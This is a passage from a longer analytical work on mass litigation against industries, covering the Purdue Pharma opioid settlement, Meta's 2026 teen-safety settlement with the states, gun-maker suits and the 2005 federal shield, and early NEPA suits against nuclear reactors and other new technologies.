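Purdue Pharma launched the opioid painkiller OxyContin in 1996 and pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading doctors about its risks. It filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing thousands of suits. Its owners, the Sackler family, had withdrawn about $11 billion from the company in the years before and did not file for bankruptcy themselves. They offered up to $6 billion to Purdue's creditors if the court would end every opioid claim against them, including those of people who had not agreed to the deal.

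In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court rejected this arrangement by five votes to four. The majority held that bankruptcy law does not let a court cancel claims against people who are not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. Congress had made an exception for asbestos by creating the channeling injunction after the Johns-Manville case, but it had not made one for opioids. The dissenters warned that victims might receive less or nothing.

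Instead the Sacklers offered more money. The new plan, which took effect on May 1, 2026, is worth about $7.4 billion, of which the family will pay $6.5 billion to $7 billion over 15 years. Creditors could refuse to release the Sacklers and keep their right to sue, but they then received a smaller payment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. More than 99% of voting creditors supported the plan. Individual victims will receive up to $865 million in total, and most of the rest goes to governments, according to *Purdue Pharma completes chapter 11 restructuring* by Davis Polk, Purdue's law firm. The ruling delayed the settlement by about two years, but it took away a legal protection that the Sacklers had expected to get for a smaller payment.

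### What the companies must do differently

The settlements restrict how companies sell opioids. Except for Johnson & Johnson, they leave the companies, or Purdue's successor, free to keep selling them.

| Company | What it accepted | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Distributors | Share shipment data through an independent clearinghouse; block and report suspicious orders | Supply pharmacies that pass the checks |
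| Johnson & Johnson | Stop selling opioids in the US and lobbying about them | Sell its other drugs |
| Pharmacy chains | Check prescriptions for warning signs; monitor prescribers | Fill opioid prescriptions |
| Purdue's successor, Knoa Pharma | No opioid marketing, no lobbying, no bonuses based on opioid sales; an independent monitor | Make and sell opioids, including OxyContin |
| Purdue and the Sacklers | Publish more than 30 million documents | The family keeps the rest of its fortune |

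The clearinghouse addresses the problem that a pharmacy could spread its orders among several distributors, each of which saw only its own sales. Pharmacists have since complained that the tighter limits leave them short of other controlled medicines, including drugs for anxiety and attention disorders.

Johnson & Johnson gave up little, because it was already leaving the opioid business. The family that owned Purdue lost the company, which no longer exists, but Knoa makes and sells the same pills under a board with no connection to Purdue. On the scale of restraint, most of these terms reach the third step, a change in marketing, or the fourth, a change in how the company handles the product.

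The documents may matter longer than the sales rules. The University of California, San Francisco, which also hosts the tobacco papers, and Johns Hopkins University have run an archive of opioid industry documents since 2021. The Purdue papers will greatly expand what researchers can read.

### Prescriptions fell and deaths rose

American pharmacies filled about 255 million opioid prescriptions in 2012, the peak year. The number fell to about 191 million in 2017 and about 143 million in 2020. More than half of the decline came by 2017, when most governments were only beginning to sue. States had begun tracking prescriptions, prosecutors had closed clinics that sold them, and in 2016 federal health officials advised doctors to prescribe less. Regulators had also pressed the distributors. By 2013 McKesson, which the DEA had reprimanded, was raising pharmacies' limits less often, four years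 before Huntington sued. The suits may have helped keep prescribing down after 2017, but the other measures were still in force.

Prescriptions fell, but opioid overdose deaths in the United States rose from about 23,000 in 2012 to about 82,000 in 2022. Prescription opioids caused most of the early deaths, followed by heroin and then illegally made fentanyl, which is far stronger. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, were involved in about nine in ten of the 2022 deaths. None of the settling companies supplied illegal fentanyl, so conduct terms could do little to reduce its use.

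Restricting pills may have harmed some people who were already addicted. In 2010 Purdue changed OxyContin to make it harder to crush and inject. The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula compared states where many people had misused the old version with states where few had, and found that heroin deaths then rose much faster where misuse had been common. The government lawsuits did not cause that change, but it suggests that restricting a product can do harm when its users can buy a more dangerous substitute.

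Opioid deaths fell to about 55,000 in 2024. By then settlement money was paying for treatment and for naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. But governments were also buying naloxone with other funds, and the supply of illegal fentanyl was changing, so it is unclear from the timing alone how much the settlements contributed. Courthouse News, covering the Albertsons trial, reported that the death rate in Washington State had fallen since 2023 but remained well above its level before the Covid-19 pandemic.

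### How governments spend the money

State officials remembered that legislatures had spent most of the tobacco payments on things unrelated to tobacco, so the agreements with the distributors and Johnson & Johnson require governments to spend at least 85% of the money on addressing the opioid crisis. Governments have a lot of freedom in how they do this, and not all of them have to publish a full account of their spending.

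KFF Health News, Johns Hopkins University and the nonprofit Shatterproof tracked the settlement money and found that state and local governments received more than $6 billion in 2022 and 2023. Governments had spent or committed about a third of it and set aside another third for later. The researchers could not trace the rest, because many governments had published no reports. Slow spending can be reasonable, since payments will continue for years and a county may need time to open a treatment center, but the missing reports are harder to defend. New Jersey's state comptroller found that the township of Irvington had spent more than $600,000 of its settlement money on concerts, which officials described as opioid awareness events.

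## Social media: Meta's 2026 settlement with the states

Unlike the drug companies sued over opioids, social media companies had a federal statute to protect them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Someone defamed by a letter in a newspaper can sue the newspaper, but if the same letter is posted on Facebook, the victim can usually sue only the person who wrote it. For two decades this rule ended most suits over social media before discovery. Yet in August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay most of the states up to $17.1 billion and to restrict how teenagers use both apps.

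### Suing over the design

Plaintiffs got past Section 230 by suing over features the companies had built, such as endless feeds, autoplaying videos and nighttime notifications. They argued that a company is responsible for its own designs, and that these features can keep a child awake whatever the posts contain. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, accepted a version of this argument. Three young men had died in a car crash at over 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. The court let parents sue because their claim concerned the filter rather than anything a user had posted.

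The companies reply that the distinction is artificial because people wouldn't scroll for hours through posts that bored them. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who manages the federal suits against social media companies in Oakland, California, partly agreed in a 2023 ruling on the injury claims. She let plaintiffs sue over weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 blocked claims over the companies' failure to set default time limits or shut children out at night.

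The states also made two other claims to get around Section 230. They accused Meta of misleading the public about safety, and Section 230 does not protect a company's own statements. They also accused it of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which forbids websites to collect data from children under 13 without a parent's permission. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not bar that state's design claims against Meta, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for advertisers. In August a federal judge ruled in a separate case that algorithmic feeds for minors were not protected speech, which weakened the companies' other main defense, the First Amendment. States have since copied this approach in suits against OpenAI.

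### Meta's research on teenagers

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal research to *The Wall Street Journal*. The newspaper reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image, especially among girls, and a group of attorneys general began to investigate, according to Newsday. The states sued in October 2023 (Minnesota Attorney General, 2026).

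Discovery then gave the states far more than Haugen had copied. Only 0.165% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on a prompt to take a ten-minute break after long scrolling. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's teen well-being team, raised the figure with his manager. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* reports that the manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly "to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits". Other internal data showed that less than 1% of young American users had a parent supervising their accounts, according to KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University.

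In 2020 Meta tested hiding the number of likes on posts, after research linked getting fewer likes to worse mental health among some teenagers. The states presented evidence that the company expected the change to cut its advertising revenue by 1% and then decided against making it the default. Meta has long said the results were inconclusive.

The complaint also alleged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had received a report on four million Instagram users under 13, and that researchers took care to exclude these children from their studies. That is close to the deliberate ignorance Wagner warns about. After Haugen's leak, Meta sharply reduced its internal research and data sharing, so the leak left less for later plaintiffs to find.

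### The trials before the deal

Two juries found against Meta on consecutive days in March 2026. In New Mexico, which had sued alone, the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation. In August a judge there added a $567 million abatement order and limited accounts of users under 18 to 90 hours a month.

The other verdict came in Los Angeles, in the case of a young Californian known in court as K.G.M. She said she became addicted to social media at an early age and later suffered depression and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled with her in January, before the trial, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn of the dangers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Major Tech Verdicts Serve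 to Check Industry as Regulation Stalls*. It awarded $6 million. That is a trivial sum for either company, but K.G.M.'s suit was one of thousands, and a thousand similar verdicts would cost $6 billion.

The next trial was due to start on June 15. A Kentucky school district wanted the companies to pay what it had spent on students' mental health, but all four had settled by May 21, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

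California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial before Gonzalez Rogers on August 18, as a test for the other states. They sought roughly $200 billion, and Meta had warned that damages could reach $1.4 trillion. The trial was due to last through October, but the two sides announced a settlement on August 26. They had been negotiating for more than two years, according to the State attorneys general and Meta's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The trial probably did not create the deal, but it gave Meta a strong reason to finish it, because Meta's own staff were testifying against it in public and it had already lost twice.

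Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on the day the parties filed it. A settlement must be "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy, a test that is easy to meet when both sides ask for approval. The same-day decision left Facebook and Instagram users no time to object.

### What Meta will pay

Forty-seven states, the District of Columbia and three territories joined the settlement, in which Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

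| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed installments | $11.66 billion |
| Ten further installments if rivals accept similar duties | $5.02 billion |
| Older complaints over Facebook data shared with outsiders | $0.46 billion |
| States' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
| Maximum total | about $17.2 billion |

The public figures differ slightly. State officials announced up to $17.1 billion, while Meta (2026) put the payment at about $18 billion.

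The guaranteed installments would cost Meta about $8.3 billion today at the 10% return used for the earlier settlements. Each installment is $1.17 billion, less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue. Unlike the tobacco payments, the installments do not depend on how much people use the product, so they give Meta no reason to reduce the time teenagers spend on its apps, and any restraint has to come from the conduct terms.

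### What changes for teenagers

The settlement applies to users aged 13 to 17 in the participating states and territories.

| Feature | What Meta must do by default | What teenagers or parents can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Stop access after two hours across both apps | Send messages and watch videos of 22 minutes or more; a parent can raise the limit |
| Night | Block the apps from midnight to 6 a.m. | Send messages; a parent can lift the block |
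| Notifications | Mute them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and in school hours | Receive direct messages in school hours |
| Long sessions | Show a notice after 15 minutes and a pause at 60 and 90 minutes | Carry on afterwards |
| Likes | Hide the numbers | A parent can restore them |
| Face filters | Block those that imitate cosmetic surgery | Use fantasy and ordinary makeup filters |
| Feed | Offer a chronological alternative | Keep the personalized feed |
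| Autoplay | Offer a way to turn it off | Leave it on |

Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological option, and until late February 2027 to make most of the other changes, so it is too early to measure their effects on sleep or mental health.

The limits work only if Meta knows which users are teenagers. Until now it has mostly relied on the birthdays users entered. By August 2027 it must check the age of every user in the participating states, using an outside company's method or its own. An outside method may wrongly classify as adults no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of those aged 13 to 15. Meta's own methods can be less accurate at first. If Meta has not established a new user's age within 14 days, it must treat that person as a teenager. It must also build a model to find children under 13 and remove their accounts.

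The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, points out that the agreement sets no limit on how many adults Meta can mistake for teenagers. Those adults can only appeal. EFF also objects that the age checks threaten anonymity and that the settlement makes Meta track its users more closely, for instance to link accounts belonging to the same person.

An independent auditor, chosen jointly by Meta and a committee of attorneys general, will report on compliance each year for five years. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to produce a plan to correct it, but the company does not have to follow other recommendations.

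Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix (2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*) that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The auditor will publish a summary of each report without confidential material, and the first is more than a year away. By contrast, Minnesota's tobacco settlement opened millions of pages of documents to outside researchers.

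### The clause on rivals

The settlement treats Snap, TikTok and YouTube as Meta's main competitors for teenagers' time. Its strictest terms take effect only if all three accept equivalent limits on daily and night-time use, along with age checks and at least five years of outside audits. A rival can meet this condition by signing an agreement with a state, being subject to a law that imposes the same duties, or adopting the limits voluntarily and having an auditor certify them. Any new service that attracts enough American teenagers would have to do the same.

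If that happens, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour per app, its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the limits last ten years instead of five. The $5 billion also depends on rivals with annual profits above $10 billion owing the states at least as much as Meta's extra payments. For California, those payments come to about $662 million, and the state would collect at least as much from each of those rivals. A state that fails to meet the conditions within ten years gets none of the extra money.

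Meta's stated reason for the clause is that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. This is plausible, but the reason is also commercial, because a company that alone locks out its users at midnight loses users to its competitors. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert 2026) describes the clause as a way to level the playing field. Joseph McNally, a lawyer quoted in the Daily Journal, thinks it gives attorneys general an incentive to hold TikTok and YouTube to the same standards. Meta does reasonably well either way, since it keeps $5 billion and can drop the time limits after five years if its rivals refuse, and pays more but loses fewer users to them if they join.

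Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls the states' extra payment a "bounty" for imposing rules on competitors and finds no precedent for it. The tobacco settlement came close, since it cut payments to states that did not burden companies outside the deal.

Under the settlement, a participating state that gives one of the three rivals easier limits must ease Meta's too. If Meta agrees to stricter time limits with another state within two years, the participating states get them as well. If Meta settles with another state before trial for more money per person, it must pay the participating states the difference. Those states have more than 280 million residents, so each extra dollar per person that Meta offered Florida, which is still suing, could cost it over $280 million elsewhere, up to a cap of about $5 billion.

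*TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal* (Swift, 2026) reports that the three companies had said nothing publicly about matching Meta's terms two days after the deal. A month later, TikTok settled with Alabama just before a trial. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) reports the same two-hour limit and midnight block for teenagers in that state. As in Meta's deal, some of the money depends on others following, and Alabama receives up to $183.8 million more if enough other states settle with TikTok. Keller judges TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" next to Meta's. If TikTok's terms are weaker on time limits, age checks or audits, Alabama may have to relax Meta's obligations. Alabama will not receive Meta's extra money unless YouTube and Snap accept the duties too.

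### A changed product

James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal proves "the prospect of paying real money works". Supporters of the settlement can point to terms that Meta had declined to adopt on its own, of which hiding likes is the best example. One percent of Meta's current advertising revenue would be more than $2 billion a year, about twice the yearly guaranteed payment, but hiding likes only from teenagers should cost much less.

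Critics mainly object to what the settlement leaves in place. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, notes that infinite scroll remains. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that brings lawsuits, says the deal relies too heavily on parents instead of changing the algorithms that keep children on the platforms. Swift and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta's $17bn settlement with US states puts TikTok, Snap, YouTube on notice*, likewise conclude that the settlement leaves the company's core recommendation business largely intact.

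By Meta's own figures, only one teenager in 600 turns on a break prompt, so a chronological feed that teenagers have to choose will probably reach few of them, even with regular reminders. The time limit, the night block and the hidden likes apply by default, so they should affect far more people. Low parental supervision helps keep those limits in place, because a teenager needs a supervising parent to loosen them, though more parents may sign up to do so. Jain's criticism is therefore stronger for the feed and autoplay than for the limits on time.

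The settlement is the fourth step on the scale of restraint. Meta has to change the product, but it can still offer it to the same teenagers and sell advertising around it. Legislatures elsewhere have gone further. According to Platformer, at least ten countries have passed or introduced bans on social media for children under 16. Meta has removed 756,000 accounts in Australia under that country's ban.

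An American legislature might not be able to enact even the settlement's terms. Keller argues that private deals let governments obtain rules that would be unconstitutional as laws. A Lawfare article similarly called the settlement "jawboning", which means pressing a company to restrict speech that the government may not restrict itself. Gonzalez Rogers had also said in 2023 that injured users could not sue over the lack of default time limits and night blocks, both of which the settlement requires. The states may therefore have won more by settling than a verdict could have given them. Meta consented to those terms, but the adults who must now prove their age did not, and EFF's complaint on their behalf is hard to answer.

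### Claims still open

The settlement ends only the participating states' claims. Individuals, school districts, cities and tribes can continue their suits, some of which are scheduled for trial in the coming months. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta was trying to "stop the bleeding" from these cases and predicted that it would fail.

Texas, Florida and New Mexico stayed out of the settlement. Texas settled separately for about $1 billion, and Florida's attorney general accused the other states of settling for "peanuts". New Mexico's attorney general told Fortune (2026) that the deal was weaker than what his state had won. The settlement's time limit is stricter, at two hours a day, or about 60 a month, compared with New Mexico's 90 a month, but it does not count messages or long videos. In a separate case over data privacy, a court ordered Meta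 to pay New Mexico $25 billion, more than all the participating states and territories together can receive under the settlement.

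## Guns: a lawsuit campaign ended by a liability shield

Gun makers won their federal shield while lawsuits against them were under way, whereas social media companies had theirs long before the states sued them. From 1998, more than thirty cities and counties sued gun makers and sellers, copying the states' tobacco suits. Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson after it agreed to redesign its guns and supervise its dealers. In 2005 Congress barred most such suits and told judges to dismiss those still pending.

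### What the cities claimed

New Orleans filed the first suit in October 1998, a few weeks before the states signed their settlement with the cigarette makers, and Chicago followed two weeks later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) describes the cities' different legal theories. New Orleans challenged the design of guns, arguing that makers had ignored technology that would let only a gun's registered owner fire it. Chicago sued 22 makers, 12 gun stores and 4 distributors for public nuisance, arguing that their sales practices supplied the illegal market and left the city to pay for police, firefighters and a public hospital.

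Gary, Indiana, had some of the best evidence for the second theory. Its police ran a sting and found stores that skipped background checks or sold guns to people who could not legally own one, or to "straw purchasers", who buy a gun for someone else. The city accused the makers of ignoring these sales because they profited from them. Federal officials estimated that 1.2% of dealers sold 57% of the guns used in crimes. The busiest stores would account for more crime guns even if they broke no rules, but the figure suggested that makers could do a lot to reduce the supply of crime guns by cutting off a few dealers.

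Analysts at the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency thought the cities, which did not necessarily expect to win, might be hoping to bring enough suits to make gun makers negotiate, as tobacco companies had. Gun makers were far less able than tobacco companies to pay for a long fight. Smith & Wesson, the country's largest handgun maker, had sales of $112 million in the year to April 2000, according to The Auto Channel (2001). The company said legal fees would have closed it within a year. The gun-rights commentator Kopel pointed out in *Smith & Wesson's Faustian Bargain, Part I* that its rivals were under equal pressure and did not give in.

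The cities had a harder case than the states had against tobacco. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, but most of the harm in the city suits came from criminals using guns that worked properly. In February 1999 a New York jury held several gun makers liable for a series of shootings, which encouraged cities to sue, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *States act to protect gunmakers*. The verdict did not last, and in 2001 New York's highest court decided that makers had no legal duty to prevent criminals from misusing guns they had sold lawfully, according to Smith & Wesson's annual report, *Form 10-KSB* (2002). The court also refused to divide liability by market share.

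Judges elsewhere mostly agreed. Reason's *Fizzling Lawsuits* cites a count that the industry's trade association made after Illinois's highest court rejected Chicago's suit in 2004. By that count, judges had dismissed 30 of the 33 suits that governments had filed. Seventeen of the dismissals were final, including six that resulted from new state laws, and the cities were appealing the rest.

### The Smith & Wesson agreement

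In December 1999 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) said it might sue gun makers on behalf of the country's roughly 3,200 public housing authorities. President Clinton said the aim was to change the companies' marketing, not to get their money. Ed Shultz, Smith & Wesson's chief executive, agreed to secret talks. According to *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history of the resulting deal by the campaign group Smoking Gun, another gun maker, Glock, joined the talks in February 2000 and left within weeks. Its lawyer did not believe that "smart guns", which fire only for an authorized user, were feasible.

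Smith & Wesson signed an agreement on March 17, 2000, with HUD, the Treasury, the attorneys general of New York and Connecticut, and eleven cities and counties, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Clinton Administration and State and Local Governments Reach Breakthrough Gun Safety Agreement*. The governments promised to drop their suits. HUD's *Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury* summarizes the company's promises.

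| Subject | What Smith & Wesson accepted |
|---|---|
| Locks | An external lock with every gun in 60 days and a built-in lock in 24 months |
| Children | Handguns that a child under six cannot readily fire, in 12 months |
| Smart guns | Spend 2% of gun revenue on the technology and put it in all new models in 36 months |
| Tracing | A second, hidden serial number |
| Dealers | Supply only dealers who complete every background check and avoid gun shows where other sellers do not |
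| Bulk purchases | One handgun on the day of sale, and the rest after 14 days |
| Problem dealers | Act against dealers linked to a disproportionate number of crime guns, if necessary by ending supply |
| Oversight | A five-member commission, with one member chosen by the makers |

These terms would have put the company on the fourth step of the scale of restraint, a changed product, and also made it responsible for policing its dealers. In April, Smith & Wesson played them down in a "clarification" saying that the deal mostly wrote down what it already did and bound dealers only when they sold its own guns. The Violence Policy Center, a gun control group, called the settlement a sham in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000). That was too harsh, since an outside commission and a deadline for smart guns were plainly new. But the company's reading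 was narrower than HUD's summary, which listed a ban on authorized dealers selling semiautomatic assault weapons and did not limit the ban to Smith & Wesson's own.

### The boycott

The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main organization of American gun owners, attacked the deal within days. The NRA (2000) called it "an act of craven self-interest" and accused the company of taking it upon itself to decide national gun policy. Gun owners stopped buying Smith & Wesson's products, and a company spokesman told reporters that sales had fallen by roughly half. The company laid off about 125 workers in October.

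Smith & Wesson's British owner, Tomkins, had bought the company for $112.5 million in 1987. In May 2001 Tomkins sold it for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, an Arizona maker of trigger locks with five employees, according to the Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. That price exaggerates the damage from the boycott, because the buyer also guaranteed a $30 million debt that Smith & Wesson owed Tomkins and took over the lawsuits, which an analyst said had lowered the price. In the year to April 2002, the company's sales were $76.5 million, about a third lower than before the deal.

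HUD and the mayors of Atlanta, Detroit and Miami had tried to help by promising to buy only Smith & Wesson guns. But police forces bought only about 15% of the company's handguns, while American consumers, who could easily switch to a rival, bought about 65%. The tobacco and Meta settlements both had clauses to stop rivals from gaining an advantage. Smith & Wesson had one such safeguard. It had to put smart-gun technology in all its new guns, including existing models, only if the eight largest makers agreed. The other main terms applied to the company alone.

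No other maker signed. Andrew Cuomo, who had led the talks as HUD secretary, later wrote that the others had decided to wait for the 2000 election. Texas, George W. Bush's home state, had already given gun makers immunity, and they expected him to support the same nationwide.

Waiting made financial sense even though nobody could be sure Congress would act. In the earlier example, a threat of damages worth $0.9 billion today justified a $0.5 billion redesign. If managers think Congress has an even chance of passing a shield first, the threat is worth only about $0.47 billion, and the redesign would cost more than it saves.

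The agreement lapsed without a court ruling. HUD's summary had described it as enforceable as both a contract and a court order. But in its 2002 annual report, Smith & Wesson said it did not consider the deal legally binding, and that HUD had informally confirmed it would not enforce the deal. Nine of the cities and counties that signed had suits pending against the company, and none had dropped the company from its suit on the agreed terms. Research on smart guns continued with $1.3 million in federal grants that year, slightly more than the 2% of gun revenue the company had promised to spend.

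### The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act

Thirteen states had barred cities from suing gun makers by 2000, and more than thirty had by March 2003, according to NRA-ILA's *It's Time for Congress to End Lawsuits* (2003), a page from the NRA's lobbying arm. Congress followed with a federal liability shield in October 2005, which passed by 65 votes to 31 in the Senate and 283 to 144 in the House, according to Gun Owners of America's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act 101*.

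The U.S. Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022) bars civil suits against gun makers, sellers and their trade associations over harm that results from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. It covers suits by governments as well as injured people, and suits for injunctions and abatement as well as damages, so it blocks the public nuisance claims the cities relied on. It required courts to dismiss such pending cases immediately. It has six exceptions.

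| Exception | Who can still sue |
|---|---|
| Criminal transfer | Someone directly harmed, if a court has convicted the supplier of knowingly providing a gun for a serious crime |
| Careless sale | A victim, if the seller should have known the buyer was likely to misuse the gun, or broke a safety law |
| Knowing violation of a law on selling or marketing guns | A victim or government, if the violation was a direct enough cause of the harm |
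| Contract or warranty | A buyer who did not get what the seller promised |
| Defect | Someone injured by a faulty gun, unless a person fired it in a deliberate criminal act |
| Federal enforcement | The US attorney general, under the main federal gun laws |

Supporters of the bill argued that a single successful suit might destroy the industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of about 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved gun companies, and that most of these companies were private, so nobody could check what they spent on lawyers. The number of suits is a poor measure of their cost, since one city could claim hundreds of millions of dollars. The opponents had a better argument about the bill's scope, because Congress had dropped a provision from an earlier version that let victims sue over gross negligence that led to a death or injury.

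In the Act's findings, Congress also accused the plaintiffs of using judges to get around the legislature. Viscusi had made a similar complaint about the tobacco lawsuits.

### What happened to the pending suits

Courts had to decide which laws counted under the third exception, often called the predicate exception because it depends on the violation of another law. New York City relied on a state law against criminal nuisance. In 2008 the Second Circuit ruled that the Act barred the city's suit. It found the nuisance law too general, because the exception covers laws that regulate guns or clearly concern their sale. The next year the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar claim based on California's nuisance law.

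Gary's suit survived much longer. An Indiana appeals court let it continue in 2007 because the city had accused the makers of being accomplices to illegal sales. Indiana's legislature changed the state's own immunity law in 2015 to cover the suit, but the courts still refused to dismiss it. In June 2023, nearly 24 years after the city sued, the trial court allowed discovery to go forward, which the city's lawyers hoped would show what the makers knew about their dealers. In March 2024 the governor signed another law aimed at ending the case. The Conversation's *Gary, Indiana's lawsuit against gunmakers is shot down by a new law*, by a law scholar who had followed the suit from the start, described dismissal as all but certain. The industry's trade association says the makers had readily handed over sales records and let the city question their executives.

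Judges and state legislatures had defeated most of the suits before the federal Act passed, so the Act was not the main reason the campaign failed. It stopped the remaining suits and discouraged new ones. It may also have helped the companies sell more guns. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 study that attributes an increase in handgun production and sales to the Act, although more states also made it easier to carry handguns in those years.

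### Ways through the shield

Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012 sued Remington, the maker of the rifle used in the shooting, over its marketing. They claimed that the advertisements promoted the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings" and appealed to the killer, who had dreamed of joining the army. In 2019 the state's highest court ruled that Connecticut's Unfair Trade Practices Act, which does not mention guns, applied to the marketing of guns and therefore fell within the predicate exception. The families settled for $73 million in 2022. Remington had already gone bankrupt twice and broken up, so its insurers paid, and the company had no business left to change. The documents the families insisted on releasing were probably more useful to other plaintiffs than the money.

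Mexico tried to use the same exception. In 2021 it sued seven American gun makers and a distributor, accusing them of knowingly supplying drug cartels through corrupt dealers. About two-thirds of the guns that Mexican authorities recovered and US officials traced between 2019 and 2024 had come from the United States. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the two remaining companies, one of them Smith & Wesson. The court held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the companies helped dealers break the law, rather than just knew that some dealers did. The ruling also weakens the accomplice argument that had kept Gary's suit alive.

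State legislatures have had more success by passing laws designed to fit the exception. New York's 2021 statute requires gun companies to use reasonable safeguards against trafficking, theft and straw purchases, and lets officials and members of the public sue companies that do not. At least nine states now have such laws. The Second Circuit upheld New York's law in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's appeal on June 15, 2026 (Stempel 2026, *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law*). A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and companies can still argue that the federal Act bars a particular suit. But states can now use the exception to allow many of the lawsuits that Congress blocked.

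Congress could close it again by passing the U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), which would rewrite the 2005 law to clarify the "broad scope of immunity". Its sponsors introduced it in both chambers on June 11, four days before the Supreme Court's decision, according to the Congressional Record's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*. Members of Congress have introduced bills to repeal all or part of the 2005 law in every Congress since 2013, without success.

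### How much depends on guns

The city suits never made gun makers pay on the scale of the tobacco or opioid companies, and the one major redesign they produced collapsed. An industry with loyal customers and a legislature willing to help can defeat a litigation campaign before plaintiffs obtain its money or most of its documents. Several conditions in the gun case are unusual. Smokers did not boycott Philip Morris for settling with the states, but many gun owners see a limit on gun sales as an attack on a constitutional right, and the Act's findings begin with the Second Amendment. These owners also belong to organizations that can reduce a company's sales and a politician's votes. The plaintiffs had to blame makers for other people's crimes, and the companies were small enough for supporters to say that one verdict might close them.

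Wealth does not guarantee an industry a liability shield. The cigarette makers were far richer than the gun makers, but in 1998 they failed to persuade Congress to limit future suits. Still, such shields are common. When Senator Dianne Feinstein objected in 2005 that no other industry had such immunity, websites already had Section 230 and Congress had long capped liability for nuclear accidents. Lawmakers have since proposed protections for AI companies.

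## Suits to stop a technology before it does harm

The suits over asbestos, tobacco, lead paint, opioids, social media and guns all followed injuries. In three other cases, plaintiffs asked federal judges to stop a technology before it had hurt anyone. Their suits helped stall the licensing of nuclear reactors in 1971 and delayed the first planned outdoor test of genetically engineered bacteria in 1984, but did not delay the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The first two succeeded because a federal agency had neglected an environmental review, and no judge found the technology itself too dangerous.

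### A duty to look first

All three suits relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on January 1, 1970. Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must write an environmental impact statement describing the likely effects and the alternatives. An agency that expects no significant effect can write a shorter environmental assessment, but it must include enough evidence to support that conclusion. Approving or funding someone else's project can count as a federal action.

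Judges ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the environmental effects. An agency that has done so may still approve a harmful project.

| Case | Plaintiffs | What they wanted | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert Cliffs, 1971 | A local coalition, the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation | Full review of reactors already under construction, with building suspended if necessary | 10 to 17 months in reactor licensing | Both reactors opened |
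| Foundation on Economic Trends, 1984–85 | Three environmental groups and four individuals, including the activist Jeremy Rifkin | A block on one release of bacteria and on all similar releases | Nearly three years for the first release, nine months for the others | Release went ahead in 1987 |
| Sancho, 2008–10 | Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist | A ban on operating the collider | None | Dismissed |

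### Calvert Cliffs

In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed nuclear power, let a Baltimore utility start building two reactors at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay. Scientists at Johns Hopkins University warned that the plant's warm discharge water could do harm and that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, could build up in seafood. There was little evidence of danger. The AEC found no sign that tritium became concentrated in living things, and a commission appointed by Maryland's governor expected very little harm from the heat.

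The plaintiffs first planned to sue over the warm water, according to *Environmental Law and Litigation*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over reactor licensing from the AEC. Their lawyer, Anthony Roisman, warned that a major suit could be extremely costly and suggested petitioning the AEC under the new Act instead. The AEC rejected the petition and published weak rules, so the plaintiffs went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

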